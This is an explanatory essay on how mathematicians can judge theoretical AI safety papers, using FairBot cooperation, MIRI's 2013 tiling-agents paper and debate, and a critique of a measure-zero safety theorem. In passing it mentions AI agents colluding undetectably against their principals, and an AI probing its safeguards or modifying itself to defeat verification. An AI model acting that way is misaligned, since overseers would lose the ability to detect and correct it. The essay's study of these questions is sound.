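# How a mathematician outside AI can judge a theoretical AI safety paper

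## What is an outside mathematician being asked to judge?

AI safety research is the study of how to build and run artificial intelligence systems without serious harm to people. Much of its difficulty comes from how developers make these systems. A modern AI system is a neural network, a function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the function does well on a set of examples. Developers can observe what the resulting network does, but they often cannot explain how it does it or predict what it will do on inputs unlike the training examples.

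The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes alignment research, one large part of the field, as work on making AI follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda whose planning committee included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, divides the building of reliable systems into specifying what a system is for, designing it, and verifying that it works as specified. A separate chapter covers monitoring systems once they are running. Much of this work is experimental, but some funders doubt that experiments will be enough. The Alignment Project, an international fund, argues that high assurance will also need formal guarantees. It hopes that a good mathematical definition of some intuitive idea about AI security will make the subject far more tractable, as the definition of entropy did for information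 theory.

A theoretical AI safety paper proves or conjectures something about a mathematical model of an AI system, and the result is meant to help make AI safe. An outside mathematician, someone with research-level mathematics and little or no knowledge of AI, can often follow every line of such a paper without knowing whether it matters.

### From a worry to a theorem and back

Most of these papers have four parts, labeled or not: an informal worry about AI, a formal model, a theorem about the model, and a claim that the theorem bears on real systems. The Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) retells a good example in *Math for AI Safety*. The worry is that AI agents acting for people may fail to cooperate with one another when cooperation would be better for everyone. The model is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other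 does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players are programs that read each other's source code before they move. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that its opponent will cooperate with it.

Barász, Christiano and four colleagues proved in 2014 that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each waits for a proof that the other cooperates. Let φ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate, and write □φ for the arithmetical statement that φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic. If φ has a proof, each FairBot eventually finds the proof it needs and cooperates. Peano arithmetic can verify this fact about the two programs, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, whenever Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ. So φ has a proof,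 and both FairBots cooperate. FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true facts about what the programs do.

The claim about real systems is a judgement about what AI agents will be like, and no step of the Löb argument supports it. Levine calls games between programs "a natural model" of interactions between AI agents, because such agents may be able to inspect one another more fully than people can.

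### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether the FairBot paper is any good may want to know any of these things:

- Are the proofs correct?
- Are the results new, and was the work hard to do?
- Does the mathematical model match the AI systems in question?
- Would solving the problem reduce the risk from AI?

A paper's technical quality consists of its correctness, novelty and difficulty. Model fit is how well the mathematical model matches the AI systems the paper is meant to help us understand. Significance is how much the result would help make AI safe, which depends on the theorem, the model fit and the importance of the problem.

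A result's mathematical difficulty, its importance and its effect on risk are separate questions. Levine describes the FairBot proof as a simple application of Löb's theorem, but he finds the result deeply surprising and thinks it could matter. A reader who grades by difficulty would give it a modest mark. Levine also argues both ways on whether the result would reduce risk. Agents that can read one another could escape the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they could also collude against the people they work for, in ways that humans can neither match nor detect. A reader could therefore accept the theorem and the model and still be unsure whether more work of this sort would make AI safer or more dangerous.

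An invented paper illustrates the gap. Suppose a company retrains its AI system every few months, and some researchers worry that each retraining moves the system's values a little further from what the company wanted. They model the possible values as points in a complete metric space and each retraining as a random map from that space to itself, and they assume that these maps shrink distances on average. They then prove that the influence of the starting point decays exponentially and that the distribution of values converges to a unique limit. Their rate is sharp, and they use weaker independence assumptions than earlier work. The proof is correct and took two years. In the paper's last paragraph, they conclude that drift limits itself, so regular retraining is safe.

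A probabilist could review this paper favorably. But it gives no way to measure the distance between two networks' values, and no evidence that retraining shrinks that distance. The paper assumes this contraction because the theorem needs it. Even if the model fitted perfectly, the system would end up with the same limiting distribution of values wherever it started, so getting the values right at the beginning would make no difference in the long run. The limiting distribution could be dreadful. People had reason to fear bad values, and a proof that the drift levels off doesn't show that the values will be good.

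Real papers are seldom this lopsided, but people in the field worry about the same weakness. The organisers of the *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge* call the gap between theory and practice in AI safety "currently large". In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter warned that researchers must make their problems tractable without removing all relevance to AI, and a working mathematician agreed. Levine presents a theorem of Richens and Everitt about agents that keep performing well when someone intervenes on their environment. By this theorem, one can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from such an agent's choices, exactly if the agent is optimal and approximately if it is nearly optimal. Levine points out that the theorem assumes a simple setting in which the agent's decision does not change the environmental variables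 that affect its score. That assumption does not hold for an agent that browses the web and runs code.

Disagreement about importance can go deeper than disagreement about fit. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) writes that people working in AI treat superintelligence partly as "a cool doomsday scenario to scare all of us with". A reader who shares that view will see little significance in almost any safety theorem. The post *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* is about a new nonprofit team that will study mathematical models of ideal reasoning and decision-making. Its author is joining the team, but expects most AI safety work, including the team's, to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon, and gives priority to slowing the AI race. Klainerman and this author could agree that a proof is correct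 and still both doubt that it will help much, Klainerman because the danger seems exaggerated and the post's author because it seems too close.

### Argument and endorsement

A reader who has checked a paper's proofs and wants to judge its significance can look for an object-level argument, which gives reasons about the paper's content, such as the objection that no evidence supports a contraction assumption. Or the reader can look for an endorsement, an expert's statement that a paper or research programme is worthwhile, and take it as evidence without being able to check it fully. A 2013 dispute over one safety paper made this choice explicit.

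Laypeople cannot follow the proof or assess the model, so they rely on endorsement and usually know that they are doing so. AI researchers are better placed to argue about whether the model fits real AI systems, because they have trained systems of the relevant kind and have some sense of what those systems do. An outside mathematician is in a more awkward position than either group, because they can check the proof, often better than an AI researcher could, and are tempted to judge the whole project by it. An elegant proof raises their opinion of the project and a routine one lowers it, though neither is much evidence of whether the model fits.

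A second difficulty is that object-level arguments about fit tend to depend on facts about AI. Singular learning theory, for example, uses algebraic geometry to study which solutions a learning process tends to reach. Watanabe's central theorem puts the expected error after n examples at λ/n to leading order, where λ measures how degenerate the set of best solutions is. A geometer can follow that, but the theorem concerns Bayesian learning, which averages over all settings of the network's parameters, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path downhill. Levine says that the theory is exact only in the Bayesian case, but that the two methods are closer than they look, and he cites a derivation of gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian rule. The reader can check the derivation, but whether the approximation is good enough for a network with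 billions of parameters depends on experiments that the reader has not run and would struggle to assess, so the reader has to take other people's word for that part of the argument.

Some researchers doubt that argument can convince newcomers at all. A former alignment researcher wrote in the LessWrong discussion that one cannot "feasibly point people at the parts of the problem that matter", but acknowledged that this belief might be a delusion. If the researcher is right, newcomers have little except endorsements to go on, and the people who give them disagree about which parts matter.

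### Levine's invitation

More mathematicians now face this choice because prominent colleagues are recruiting them. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that he was using the publicity to direct people into AI safety. In September he co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and at the end of November he made his case to the public in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026). Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which gives the conclusions of 32 mathematicians who met in October, recommends lasting partnerships with industry and government, partly to advance AI safety.

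Levine's survey, dated 13 September 2026, is the most detailed of these appeals. He says openly that preventing harm from AI is partly a mathematical problem and that he wants to recruit mathematicians to work on it. He hopes they will take what he calls the civic stance, which means asking which theorems are worth the effort of proving. He wants mathematics that helps make AI legible (people can understand how a system represents concepts internally), steerable (simple interventions change its behavior predictably) and cooperative (its dealings with people and other AIs turn out well for humanity). He sees a particular opening for mathematicians early in a system's development, when somebody has to define the desired behavior and decide how to measure it. If the makers of a content recommender never define "benefit" and measure time on the platform instead, material that leaves users angry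 or addicted can score well.

Levine organises the survey by mathematical field so that readers can find their own. Logicians and game theorists get cooperation between programs, probabilists get agents and their models of the world, algebraists get the features that networks learn, and analysts and geometers get the question of which solution training finds. Each of these sections sets out the safety stakes, explains at least one theorem and ends with open problems. Levine describes the eight problems as accessible to a working mathematician with no prior experience in AI safety, and he closes by advising readers to pick one whose language is already familiar to them.

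That is sensible advice for getting started, but a familiar problem isn't necessarily a significant one, and the problems differ in how much a newcomer must take on trust. One is based on an experiment in which researchers trained an agent on video-game levels where a coin always sat at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent kept heading right. Levine asks for the probability that a small two-layer network makes the same mistake, as a function of how often the coin's position varied in training. The reader has to trust that results about such a small network are informative about large systems, but the connection to the worry is plain. Another problem is to find a quantitative version of Löb's theorem: given a proof of its hypothesis that is k symbols long, how long must a proof of its conclusion be? From the answer, we would learn how much searching two FairBots need to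 do before they cooperate. That matters for safety only if AI agents come to rely on proofs about one another, and a logician has no special insight into whether they will.

Andrew Critch had also largely left relevance aside a decade earlier. His *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016) offered mathematicians two problems "rather than justify the relevance", because he thought they would decide whether to work on them based on intrinsic interest anyway. He then briefly gave some reasons, including that provable guarantees would reduce the need for dangerous testing. Levine says more about the stakes than Critch did, and experts including Scott Aaronson and Vincent Conitzer commented on an early draft.

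The larger collection behind the survey was vetted differently. Levine's online repository began with more than 100 pages of AI-generated open problems. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of problems in one night, and Levine asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol to audit them for openness, well-posedness and "plausible AI safety relevance". The repository's master list began with the problems that passed. During the same audit Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof of a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Critch corrected the hypothesis, and others have since proved a version of the theorem in the proof assistant Lean. Sol's judgments of relevance have had no comparable check. Levine does not say what counted as plausible, so a mathematician who picks a problem from the list is relying on a language model's judgment that it is relevant to AI safety.

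## What happened when a number theorist asked why a safety paper mattered?

In June 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, released a draft paper of about 20,000 words for mathematicians. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did the research at MIRI with Marcello Herreshoff, announced the draft on LessWrong in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* and asked readers to report mathematical errors. Jonah Sinick, a number theorist with a PhD, had read the first two pages and wasn't convinced that the problem was relevant to AI safety. He and Yudkowsky argued at length in the comments, where Yudkowsky proposed that they ask an expert whom Sinick trusted.

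### An agent that builds its successor

The paper is about AI systems that rewrite themselves or build their own successors. Suppose each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the system's goals. The chance that the goals survive a billion rewrites is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 37%. Yudkowsky wanted a method whose risks don't accumulate in this way. Proof is a natural candidate because if the axioms are true, every theorem is true, however many the system proves.

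The paper therefore models an agent that acts only on proofs. In simplified form, fix a goal G and a theory T that contains Peano arithmetic. The agent takes an action only after it finds a proof in T that the action leads to G. Now the agent considers building a successor with the same goal and the same rule. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent needs a proof that it leads to G. Checking the successor's actions one by one is no use, because the point of a smarter successor is that it will find actions the first agent has not thought of. The first agent needs a general argument, and there seems to be an easy one:

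1. The successor takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b leads to G. The first agent can verify this from the successor's source code.
2. So if the successor takes b, there is a proof in T that b leads to G.
3. If there is a proof in T that b leads to G, then b leads to G.
4. So whatever the successor does leads to G.

If this worked, the successor could approve a successor of its own by the same argument, and the design would repeat indefinitely, like tiles on a floor. But step 3 fails. Write φ for the statement that b leads to G and □φ for the statement that φ has a proof in T. Step 3 is then □φ → φ. This looks harmless to anyone who believes the axioms of T, but the first agent has to prove it in T. By Löb's theorem, if T contains Peano arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms, T can prove □φ → φ only if it can also prove φ.

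So the agent can prove step 3 for an action b only if T already proves, without relying on the successor's reasoning, that b leads to G. It would need such a proof for every action open to the successor, including the bad ones. If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every φ, including 0 = 1. Löb's theorem, which lets two FairBots cooperate, also prevents this agent from approving a copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

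The proof of Löb's theorem uses three standard facts about □. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). T also proves □φ → □□φ. By Gödel's diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). Applying the first two facts to the left-to-right half gives □L → (□□L → □φ), and the third fact reduces this to □L → □φ. Now suppose T also proves □φ → φ. Then T proves □L → φ, which is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By the first fact, T then proves □L, and therefore φ.

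One workaround is to give the first agent a stronger theory than its successor. If we add to T the axiom □φ → φ for every φ, where □ means provability in T, then an agent using the enlarged theory can approve a successor that uses T. That successor can only approve one with a weaker theory, and the same holds for each later successor. Indexing the theories by ordinals and starting from an infinite one doesn't help, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. One commenter called this weakening "telomere shortening", after the chromosome caps that shorten each time a cell divides.

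### Two partial escapes

The paper gives two constructions in which the chain of successors need not run out.

The first is a sequence of theories S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory. Each Sₙ extends T with the axiom ψ(n) → (□φ → φ) for every φ, where □ means provability in the next theory, Sₙ₊₁. If ZF is consistent, a finite computation verifies ψ(n) for any particular n, so each theory proves that whatever the next one proves is true. None of them proves ψ(n) for all n at once, which blocks Löb's argument. The drawback is that S₀ proves that some n does encode such a proof, so an agent reasoning in S₀ would conclude that set theory is inconsistent.

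The second construction adds a constant κ to the language, with the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ′)

for every φ, where □ means provability in the new theory itself and φ′ is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. The new theory does not prove κ > 0, so it does not prove □φ → φ. It is consistent because, for every n, the whole numbers with κ = n are a model of it. When κ = 0 the axiom is vacuous. If κ = n gives a model, then every theorem φ is true when κ is n, so φ′ is true when κ is n + 1, and κ = n + 1 gives a model too. When the successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the first agent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1. Since κ can be as large as we like, there is no fixed step at which the chain has to end. But it is hard to say what κ would stand for in a real agent's picture of the world.

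Yudkowsky acknowledged the paper's limits. The abstract describes the extension to probabilistic environments as "very crude" and leaves open how a self-modifying agent should choose when it reasons with probabilities. The announcement says that first-order logic is a poor way to represent most environments outside a computer chip, and that the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work. Yudkowsky defended the paper with an analogy to chess. He argued that a description of how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is far from Deep Blue, but someone who couldn't give even that description would be too confused about chess to build a program that plays it. He conceded that he couldn't be certain the paper's problems relate to real AI in the same way.

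### "Why this formalisation?"

Sinick accepted that an AI's goals might drift and that this could be dangerous, but he asked why he should expect this model to resemble the AI that people would eventually build. He wrote that one could also model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its weights by studying which ones win games. He suggested that there might be something like 10¹⁰ models with similar chances of being realised, so safety work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. He thought that spreading rationality, or building the skills of people who care about global welfare, would do more to reduce the risk.

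Yudkowsky found this baffling. He replied that every computer program is unique but the ideas behind programs carry over from one to the next, and that the same objection would discredit the previous 60 years of AI research. He said he would be just as interested in a paper about an economy that builds another economy while preserving the prices of the things people value for their own sake. He asked for concrete examples of the other models. Sinick said these would take him a while, but his best guess was that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as broadly capable as a person, would have many interacting specialised modules rather than a mathematically defined goal. He doubted that anyone could say much about its safety before experiments had narrowed the possibilities.

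They also disagreed about whether the problem would need solving. Sinick pointed out that people constantly modify themselves in small ways and that determined people keep their goals fairly stable. Yudkowsky answered that people don't make billions of modifications in sequence, so their example is no evidence that human-quality reasoning would be good enough for a system that made that many.

Sinick took the paper's value to be mainly sociological, a way of getting people to start working on the subject. Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant this at all and asked about Sinick's background in mathematics and AI. He suggested that MIRI might get an "eminent authority" to confirm some basic and widely accepted ideas about the relevance of mathematics to AI, since his own arguments might not be making sense to Sinick. He also explained that the paper used first-order logic because it already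 has the machinery for self-reference, such as Gödel numbering, which lets a theory express facts about its own proofs. He said the aim was to make an intuitive idea precise, and that an authority could skim the paper and testify that it had done so for self-modification.

Another commenter looked Sinick up and found that he was a number theorist. Yudkowsky wished he had known earlier, because he tried many arguments only on people he knew were mathematicians. Sinick replied that he knew the basics of computability and complexity theory but was unfamiliar with AI problems. He agreed that an authority might be the most efficient route. But he thought the disagreement was "at a non-technical level", and he repeated that Yudkowsky hadn't explained why this formalisation was a good one.

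Yudkowsky asked Sinick whether he would trust anybody to tell him about AI. Sinick had formed his view of the field partly from three graduate students in machine learning and from Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT who worked near many AI researchers. Yudkowsky proposed asking Aaronson to skim the paper and say whether it was roughly the sort of work a group like MIRI should start with. Sinick welcomed the idea but repeated his doubt that the work was relevant, since someone who doesn't know what sort of AI people will build could do safety research that has no bearing on safety. Similarly, he said, a child psychologist who has never interacted with children could write about good child-rearing without helping parents, and an economist who has never looked at real political data could build mathematical models from which we learn nothing about politics.

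Sinick also thought that AI research had hardly reduced our confusion about general intelligence since the 1950s. Yudkowsky said he could realistically change that view only "by persuading your authorities", because the alternative was to discuss specific advances in AI, which Sinick didn't know.

### What could an authority have settled?

Sinick had not read the technical sections, and his argument with Yudkowsky was not about the proofs. Other readers discussed those sections in the usual way, by raising specific objections and correcting each other. One objected to a footnote that said only a stronger theory can prove a weaker one consistent, since Gentzen proved Peano arithmetic consistent in a theory that is neither stronger nor weaker than it. A second offered what he thought was a simpler counterexample, Robinson arithmetic (roughly, Peano arithmetic without induction) plus an axiom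 that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and called it much weaker than Peano arithmetic. A third pointed out that it can't be weaker, because it proves something that Peano arithmetic doesn't. The second reader agreed that the two theories are incomparable, so they settled the point without needing an eminent authority.

The dispute was mainly about model fit, and secondarily about whether the problem deserved priority over other work. The testimony that Yudkowsky wanted would not have addressed either question. An authority could have confirmed that mathematics is relevant to AI, that the paper made an idea precise, and that it was a reasonable place to start. Sinick could have believed all of this without changing his mind, because a paper can make precise an idea about a kind of AI that nobody will ever build. To persuade him, the authority would have had to give him reason to believe a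 claim about which kinds of AI were likely, or about why the paper's lessons would hold for other kinds.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, reported in the thread on his correspondence with Aaronson. Aaronson doubted the value of work like MIRI's because he thought AI was probably centuries away, which made it hard to know what could help. Muehlhauser asked whether he would think the same if AI might come much sooner. Aaronson replied that if he gave significant weight to AI within a few decades, his views about the most pressing tasks "would almost certainly be different", though he didn't say how. Nothing in the exchange suggests that he had read the tiling paper. His scepticism rested on a forecast about AI, but somebody who heard only that he was sceptical of MIRI might have mistaken it for a computer scientist's verdict on the mathematics. Thirteen years of progress have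 made that forecast very hard to defend.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, joined the discussion because he thought he was probably one of the three authorities Sinick had mentioned. He found MIRI's picture of AGI mostly reasonable, except that it treated self-modification as something separate, when any system that learns is constantly modifying itself. He doubted that an AI would need, or be able, to prove its modifications safe. But he was not very confident of these intuitions, and he thought it was reasonable for MIRI to carry on, because fields make progress when researchers with different intuitions pursue different programmes. His comments could have been quoted both by Sinick to support his doubts about fit and by Yudkowsky as an endorsement.

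Steinhardt's suggestion of a different model was probably more useful than his verdict. He said he would use martingales, and Benja Fallenstein, who had contributed ideas to MIRI's work on the obstacle, spelled out how this might work. Let Xₜ be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well things stand at step t, with 0 meaning permanent catastrophe. Suppose that the expected value of Xₜ₊₁, given everything known at step t, is never less than Xₜ. Since X never exceeds 1, the probability of having avoided catastrophe by any later step is at least the expected value of X at that step, which is at least X₀. So a system could keep taking risky steps forever and still have a high probability of never failing, with no logical proofs about its successors. Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem, because it doesn't tell us how to build a system with that property, and Yudkowsky could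 not see where the statistical guarantees would come from. Steinhardt thought restating the problem was valuable because the new framework suggests new approaches. They were arguing about Sinick's question of whether logic was the right formalism, and a number theorist could have followed every step.

Sinick was asking Yudkowsky for an object-level argument, but much of his own doubt already rested on other people's opinions. When a commenter cited Yudkowsky's ten years of work and the able people he had convinced as evidence that the problem was worthwhile, Sinick compared this with Roger Penrose's theory of consciousness. Penrose is brilliant and has followers, but most LessWrong readers reject the theory without having studied his arguments. Sinick said that his reasons for doubting MIRI's approach were likewise "at a meta-level rather than an object level".

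### The missing arguments

Yudkowsky needed to show that something like the Löbian obstacle would also affect agents that reason with probabilities and limited computing power. The philosopher Nick Beckstead asked for a plausible case in which a real system would run into trouble. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the FairBot paper and had helped refine the tiling research at a MIRI workshop, gave the example of an agent that can kill itself in exchange for $10. If it acts only on proofs, it can't prove that its future self won't do something worse than nothing, so it can't prove that staying alive is better. Wei Dai, another commenter, had described the same difficulty, and thought it showed a flaw in relying purely on proofs and had little to do with self-modification. Christiano replied that probabilities weaken the impossibility results, but that nobody had yet shown how an agent could reason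 well about its own reasoning. He wrote that nobody thinks the world will end because people built AIs that couldn't handle the obstacle. He valued the work as a precise problem on the way to understanding how agents can reason about themselves.

That is a fair defense of the paper as research, but much more work is needed before the paper makes any AI system safer.

Sinick needed a reason to think that the paper's ideas would not carry over, and his 10¹⁰ models aren't one, because the number matters only if each model has to be studied separately. Löb's theorem holds for every theory that contains Peano arithmetic and has a computable list of axioms, so one proof covers infinitely many cases. The better objection is that Löb's theorem implies nothing about an agent that doesn't choose its actions by proving theorems, and Sinick could have argued that the likely designs were of that kind.

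Some people close to MIRI would have agreed with him about that. In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, a participant said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and thought this was very different from what you would build if you had safety in mind from the beginning. On that view, the tiling paper was a step toward the AI that people ought to build, while Sinick was judging it as a model of the AI that they would build. A model of a safer alternative doesn't have to resemble the likely system, but its defenders have to argue that the safer design is feasible and that somebody will build it before anyone builds the kluge. Yudkowsky did not make that argument to Sinick.

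Near the end of their exchange, Yudkowsky drafted a statement of their remaining disagreement, which Sinick accepted with changes. Sinick doubted the value of MIRI's work because he knew of no research programme in AI with a reasonable chance of leading to AGI. He did not otherwise think MIRI was doing anything particularly wrong, and he would reconsider his position entirely if he learned that the field was much closer to AGI than he believed. The argument was useful because it replaced a vague doubt about one paper with a definite question about the state of AI research, which an expert could have helped answer.

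### What became of the obstacle

Yudkowsky had expected MIRI to ask some well-known researchers to skim the paper. He also thought Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, might give a quote saying that nobody should take stable goals for granted. No such quote or endorsement appears in the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. When outside experts reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, some doubted that logic-based agents were a useful model.

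Work on the broader problem continued, and the LessWrong wiki's entry *tiling agents* lists a January 2015 follow-up on "Vingean reflection", the problem of how an agent can trust a successor whose actions it can't predict in detail. The Löbian approach has since lost support. A later critic of MIRI's agenda pointed out that computer scientists routinely prove facts about how programs behave, although the general problem is undecidable, and that MIRI had not explained why these methods would fail for advanced AI. One researcher still works on tiling and regards it as perhaps the best-motivated approach in theoretical AI safety, but he has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, with less suspicious-looking solutions, and that agents are better described as maximising expected value than as proving each action safe.

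*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is an example of the newer style. Its agents maximise expected utility, and it analyses what happens when an agent is slightly wrong about what its future self will choose. An error of size ε carries through to the final result without growing, so under the right assumptions no self-modification looks better to the agent by more than ε. The design is guaranteed to tile only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

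This history partly supports both men. Yudkowsky had said that the paper would be worthwhile if it led someone to list the important properties its design lacks, and later researchers kept his question but replaced his model. Sinick had doubted that mathematical logic was the right place to start, and at least one specialist has since moved away from the part of the paper that depended on it most. Developers today train neural networks, which do not choose their actions by proving theorems. Yudkowsky had said that a realistic AI would look very different from the paper's agents, so this doesn't refute him. It is still an open question whether even the newer tiling results apply to such networks.

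## What can mathematical skill settle without knowledge of AI?

A mathematician who knows nothing about AI can still find that a theorem is false, or that it is true but doesn't support the claim in the abstract. The readers who sorted out the point about Robinson arithmetic in the comments on the tiling paper didn't need to be authorities to do it, and the same kind of checking works on papers with far larger claims.

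A mathematician can start by copying the abstract's strongest claim next to the theorem meant to support it and marking every word in the claim that has no counterpart in the theorem. They can then look for the crucial hypothesis by asking where the proof would fail without it. It also helps to try the theorem on the simplest objects it covers, such as a constant function or a network with two parameters.

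### The zero-volume theorem

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five mathematical arguments that machine learning cannot produce AI that is both highly capable and safe. The first is geometric. According to the plain-language summary, "even a single, unlearnable safety rule" forces the set of safe systems to have zero volume, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. An unlearnable rule here is one that depends on real-world context missing from the training data.

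A network with n adjustable numbers, or parameters, is a point in n-dimensional space, so a set of such networks has a volume, or Lebesgue measure. A network is robustly ε-safe if, for every input x, it gives no catastrophic output at any input within distance ε of x. Theorem 5.1 states that the robustly ε-safe ReLU networks, which combine linear maps and constants with the function max(0, t), have Lebesgue measure zero in this space.

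The theorem mentions no rule, learnable or not, and no training data. If it were true, it would be much stronger than the summary, because safe networks would have zero volume however easy the safety requirement was. That is easy to test. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 that computes

f(x) = w·max(0, x) + b,

and call an output catastrophic if it exceeds 1. If w and b both lie between −¼ and ¼, the output never exceeds ½. All these networks are safe at every input, and they fill a square of area ¼ in the plane of parameters. So the theorem is false as stated.

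The example generalizes. If the inputs form a closed and bounded set and a network's outputs all stay some fixed distance away from the catastrophic ones, a small enough change to the parameters can't make any output catastrophic. The safe networks therefore include a ball of positive volume around that network in parameter space. The ε in the definition is also redundant, because x ranges over all inputs and the condition just means that the network has no catastrophic outputs.

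The proof in the appendix uses a different definition, under which a network w is safe if its safety margin M(w), the smallest distance from any input to the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior, is at least ε. (In the example the margin is at least 2, so the theorem still fails under this definition.) Yao supposes that the safe set has positive measure. Then it has a density point w₀, meaning that the safe fraction of a ball around w₀ tends to 1 as the ball shrinks. M is continuous and its gradient is "generically" non-zero, so moving from w₀ against the gradient lowers the margin. Yao concludes that every ball around w₀ contains an unsafe network, and that this contradicts the choice of w₀.

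Neither conclusion follows. If M(w₀) is greater than ε, continuity gives a ball around w₀ on which M stays greater than ε, and that ball contains no unsafe networks. A long enough step may reach one, but the proof needs unsafe networks arbitrarily close to w₀. Even if every ball contained an unsafe network, w₀ could still be a density point, just as the irrationals have full measure even though every interval contains rational numbers. The step from empty interior to measure zero in the main text's short proof is the same mistake.

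The gradient argument supports the claim that the set where M(w) = ε has measure zero. That set is only the edge of the safe set. The safe set itself can still have positive measure, just as a disc has positive area although its edge has none.

### Exact rules and tolerances

The summary might be right about a single rule even though the theorem is wrong. Suppose a rule requires an exact value, such as an output of 0.3 on a certain input. We can write it as g(w) = 0 for a smooth function g. If the gradient of g is non-zero wherever the rule holds, then by the implicit function theorem the networks that satisfy the rule form a surface of dimension n − 1, which has measure zero.

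If we allow an error of δ and at least one network satisfies the rule exactly, then by continuity every network in some ball around it has |g(w)| ≤ δ. Within a bounded region, and for small δ, the set of all networks within this error has a volume of about 2δ times the integral of 1/|∇g| over the surface g(w) = 0, which is small but not zero. Many safety requirements are also inequalities from the start, such as a limit on the probability of some harm.

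A loss measures how far a network is from perfect. The volume of parameters with loss at most ε shrinks as ε does, at a rate that depends on the geometry. Levine compares two simple losses. For w², these parameters fill an interval of length 2√ε. For a²b² on a square, the perfect parameters form two crossing lines with no area, but the parameters with loss at most ε have an area of order √ε·log(1/ε). Around an isolated, bowl-shaped minimum in two dimensions, the area is only of order ε.

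Yao anticipates the objection about tolerances and tries to answer it with a theorem that extends the measure-zero result from perfect safety to any positive tolerance. In the proof, Yao fixes a tolerance ε, takes a smaller tolerance δ for which the safe set supposedly has measure zero, and treats the ε-safe set as a subset of the δ-safe set. The inclusion goes the other way, because a network that meets a strict tolerance also meets a looser one.

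The paper's experiment also counts against the result. Of 50,000 randomly sampled linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01. If such policies had measure zero, random sampling from a continuous distribution would have found none.

The experiment is evidence that safe policies are rare, which is a more serious worry than zero volume. If 1,000 independent requirements each hold for 90% of randomly chosen networks, about 2 networks in 10⁴⁶ meet all of them. But developers don't choose networks at random, so the argument needs a claim about training.

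### Can training reach a thin set?

Yao derives Theorem 5.2, that almost every training path misses the safe set forever, from three axioms. The first is that the safe set has Hausdorff dimension less than n − 1. Theorem 5.1, even if correct, would not establish this, because it gives only measure zero, which is a weaker condition. A plane in three-dimensional space, for example, has zero volume but dimension exactly n − 1. The second axiom is that training starts from a point drawn from a continuous distribution, and so almost surely outside the safe set. The third is that almost every path that starts outside the safe set never enters it, which, given the second, is already the theorem.

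Yao defends the third axiom by pointing out that a generic curve misses a set this thin, much as a random curve in space almost surely misses a given line. But training moves downhill on a loss rather than along a random curve. The loss x² + y² in the plane has its minimum at a single point, which has dimension 0, yet gradient descent with small steps converges to it from every starting position. The path may never reach the point exactly, but it comes within any given tolerance after finitely many steps.

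Neural networks do the same thing on a larger scale. According to *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018), if a network with n parameters fits d data points and n is greater than d, its exact fits usually form a surface of dimension n − d. With two or more data points, this surface is as thin as the first axiom requires. Yet gradient descent can converge to such surfaces from a positive-measure set of starting points. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this property to define which minima are stable, and plots a run that leaves an unstable part of the surface and converges to a point in the stable part.

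This shows only that we can't conclude training will fail to find safe networks just because they form a thin set. Training would still lead elsewhere if the loss measured safety badly.

The argument about verification holds up better. Given a logical formula, Yao constructs a policy that is safe on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. The policy is safe everywhere if and only if the formula is a tautology, so checking safety is at least as hard as recognising tautologies, which probably has no efficient general method. The reduction is standard and the reasoning is sound. The summary concludes from this that checks could outlast the universe, but the theorem only rules out a fast method that works for every policy. Developers might still build a system that is easy to check.

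Yao replies that worst cases are the right ones to consider, because a capable AI will seek out the inputs on which its safeguards fail. But the AI would be searching over the inputs to one system, whereas the hardness comes from varying the system itself. The reply is stronger if the AI has modified itself to make the check harder.

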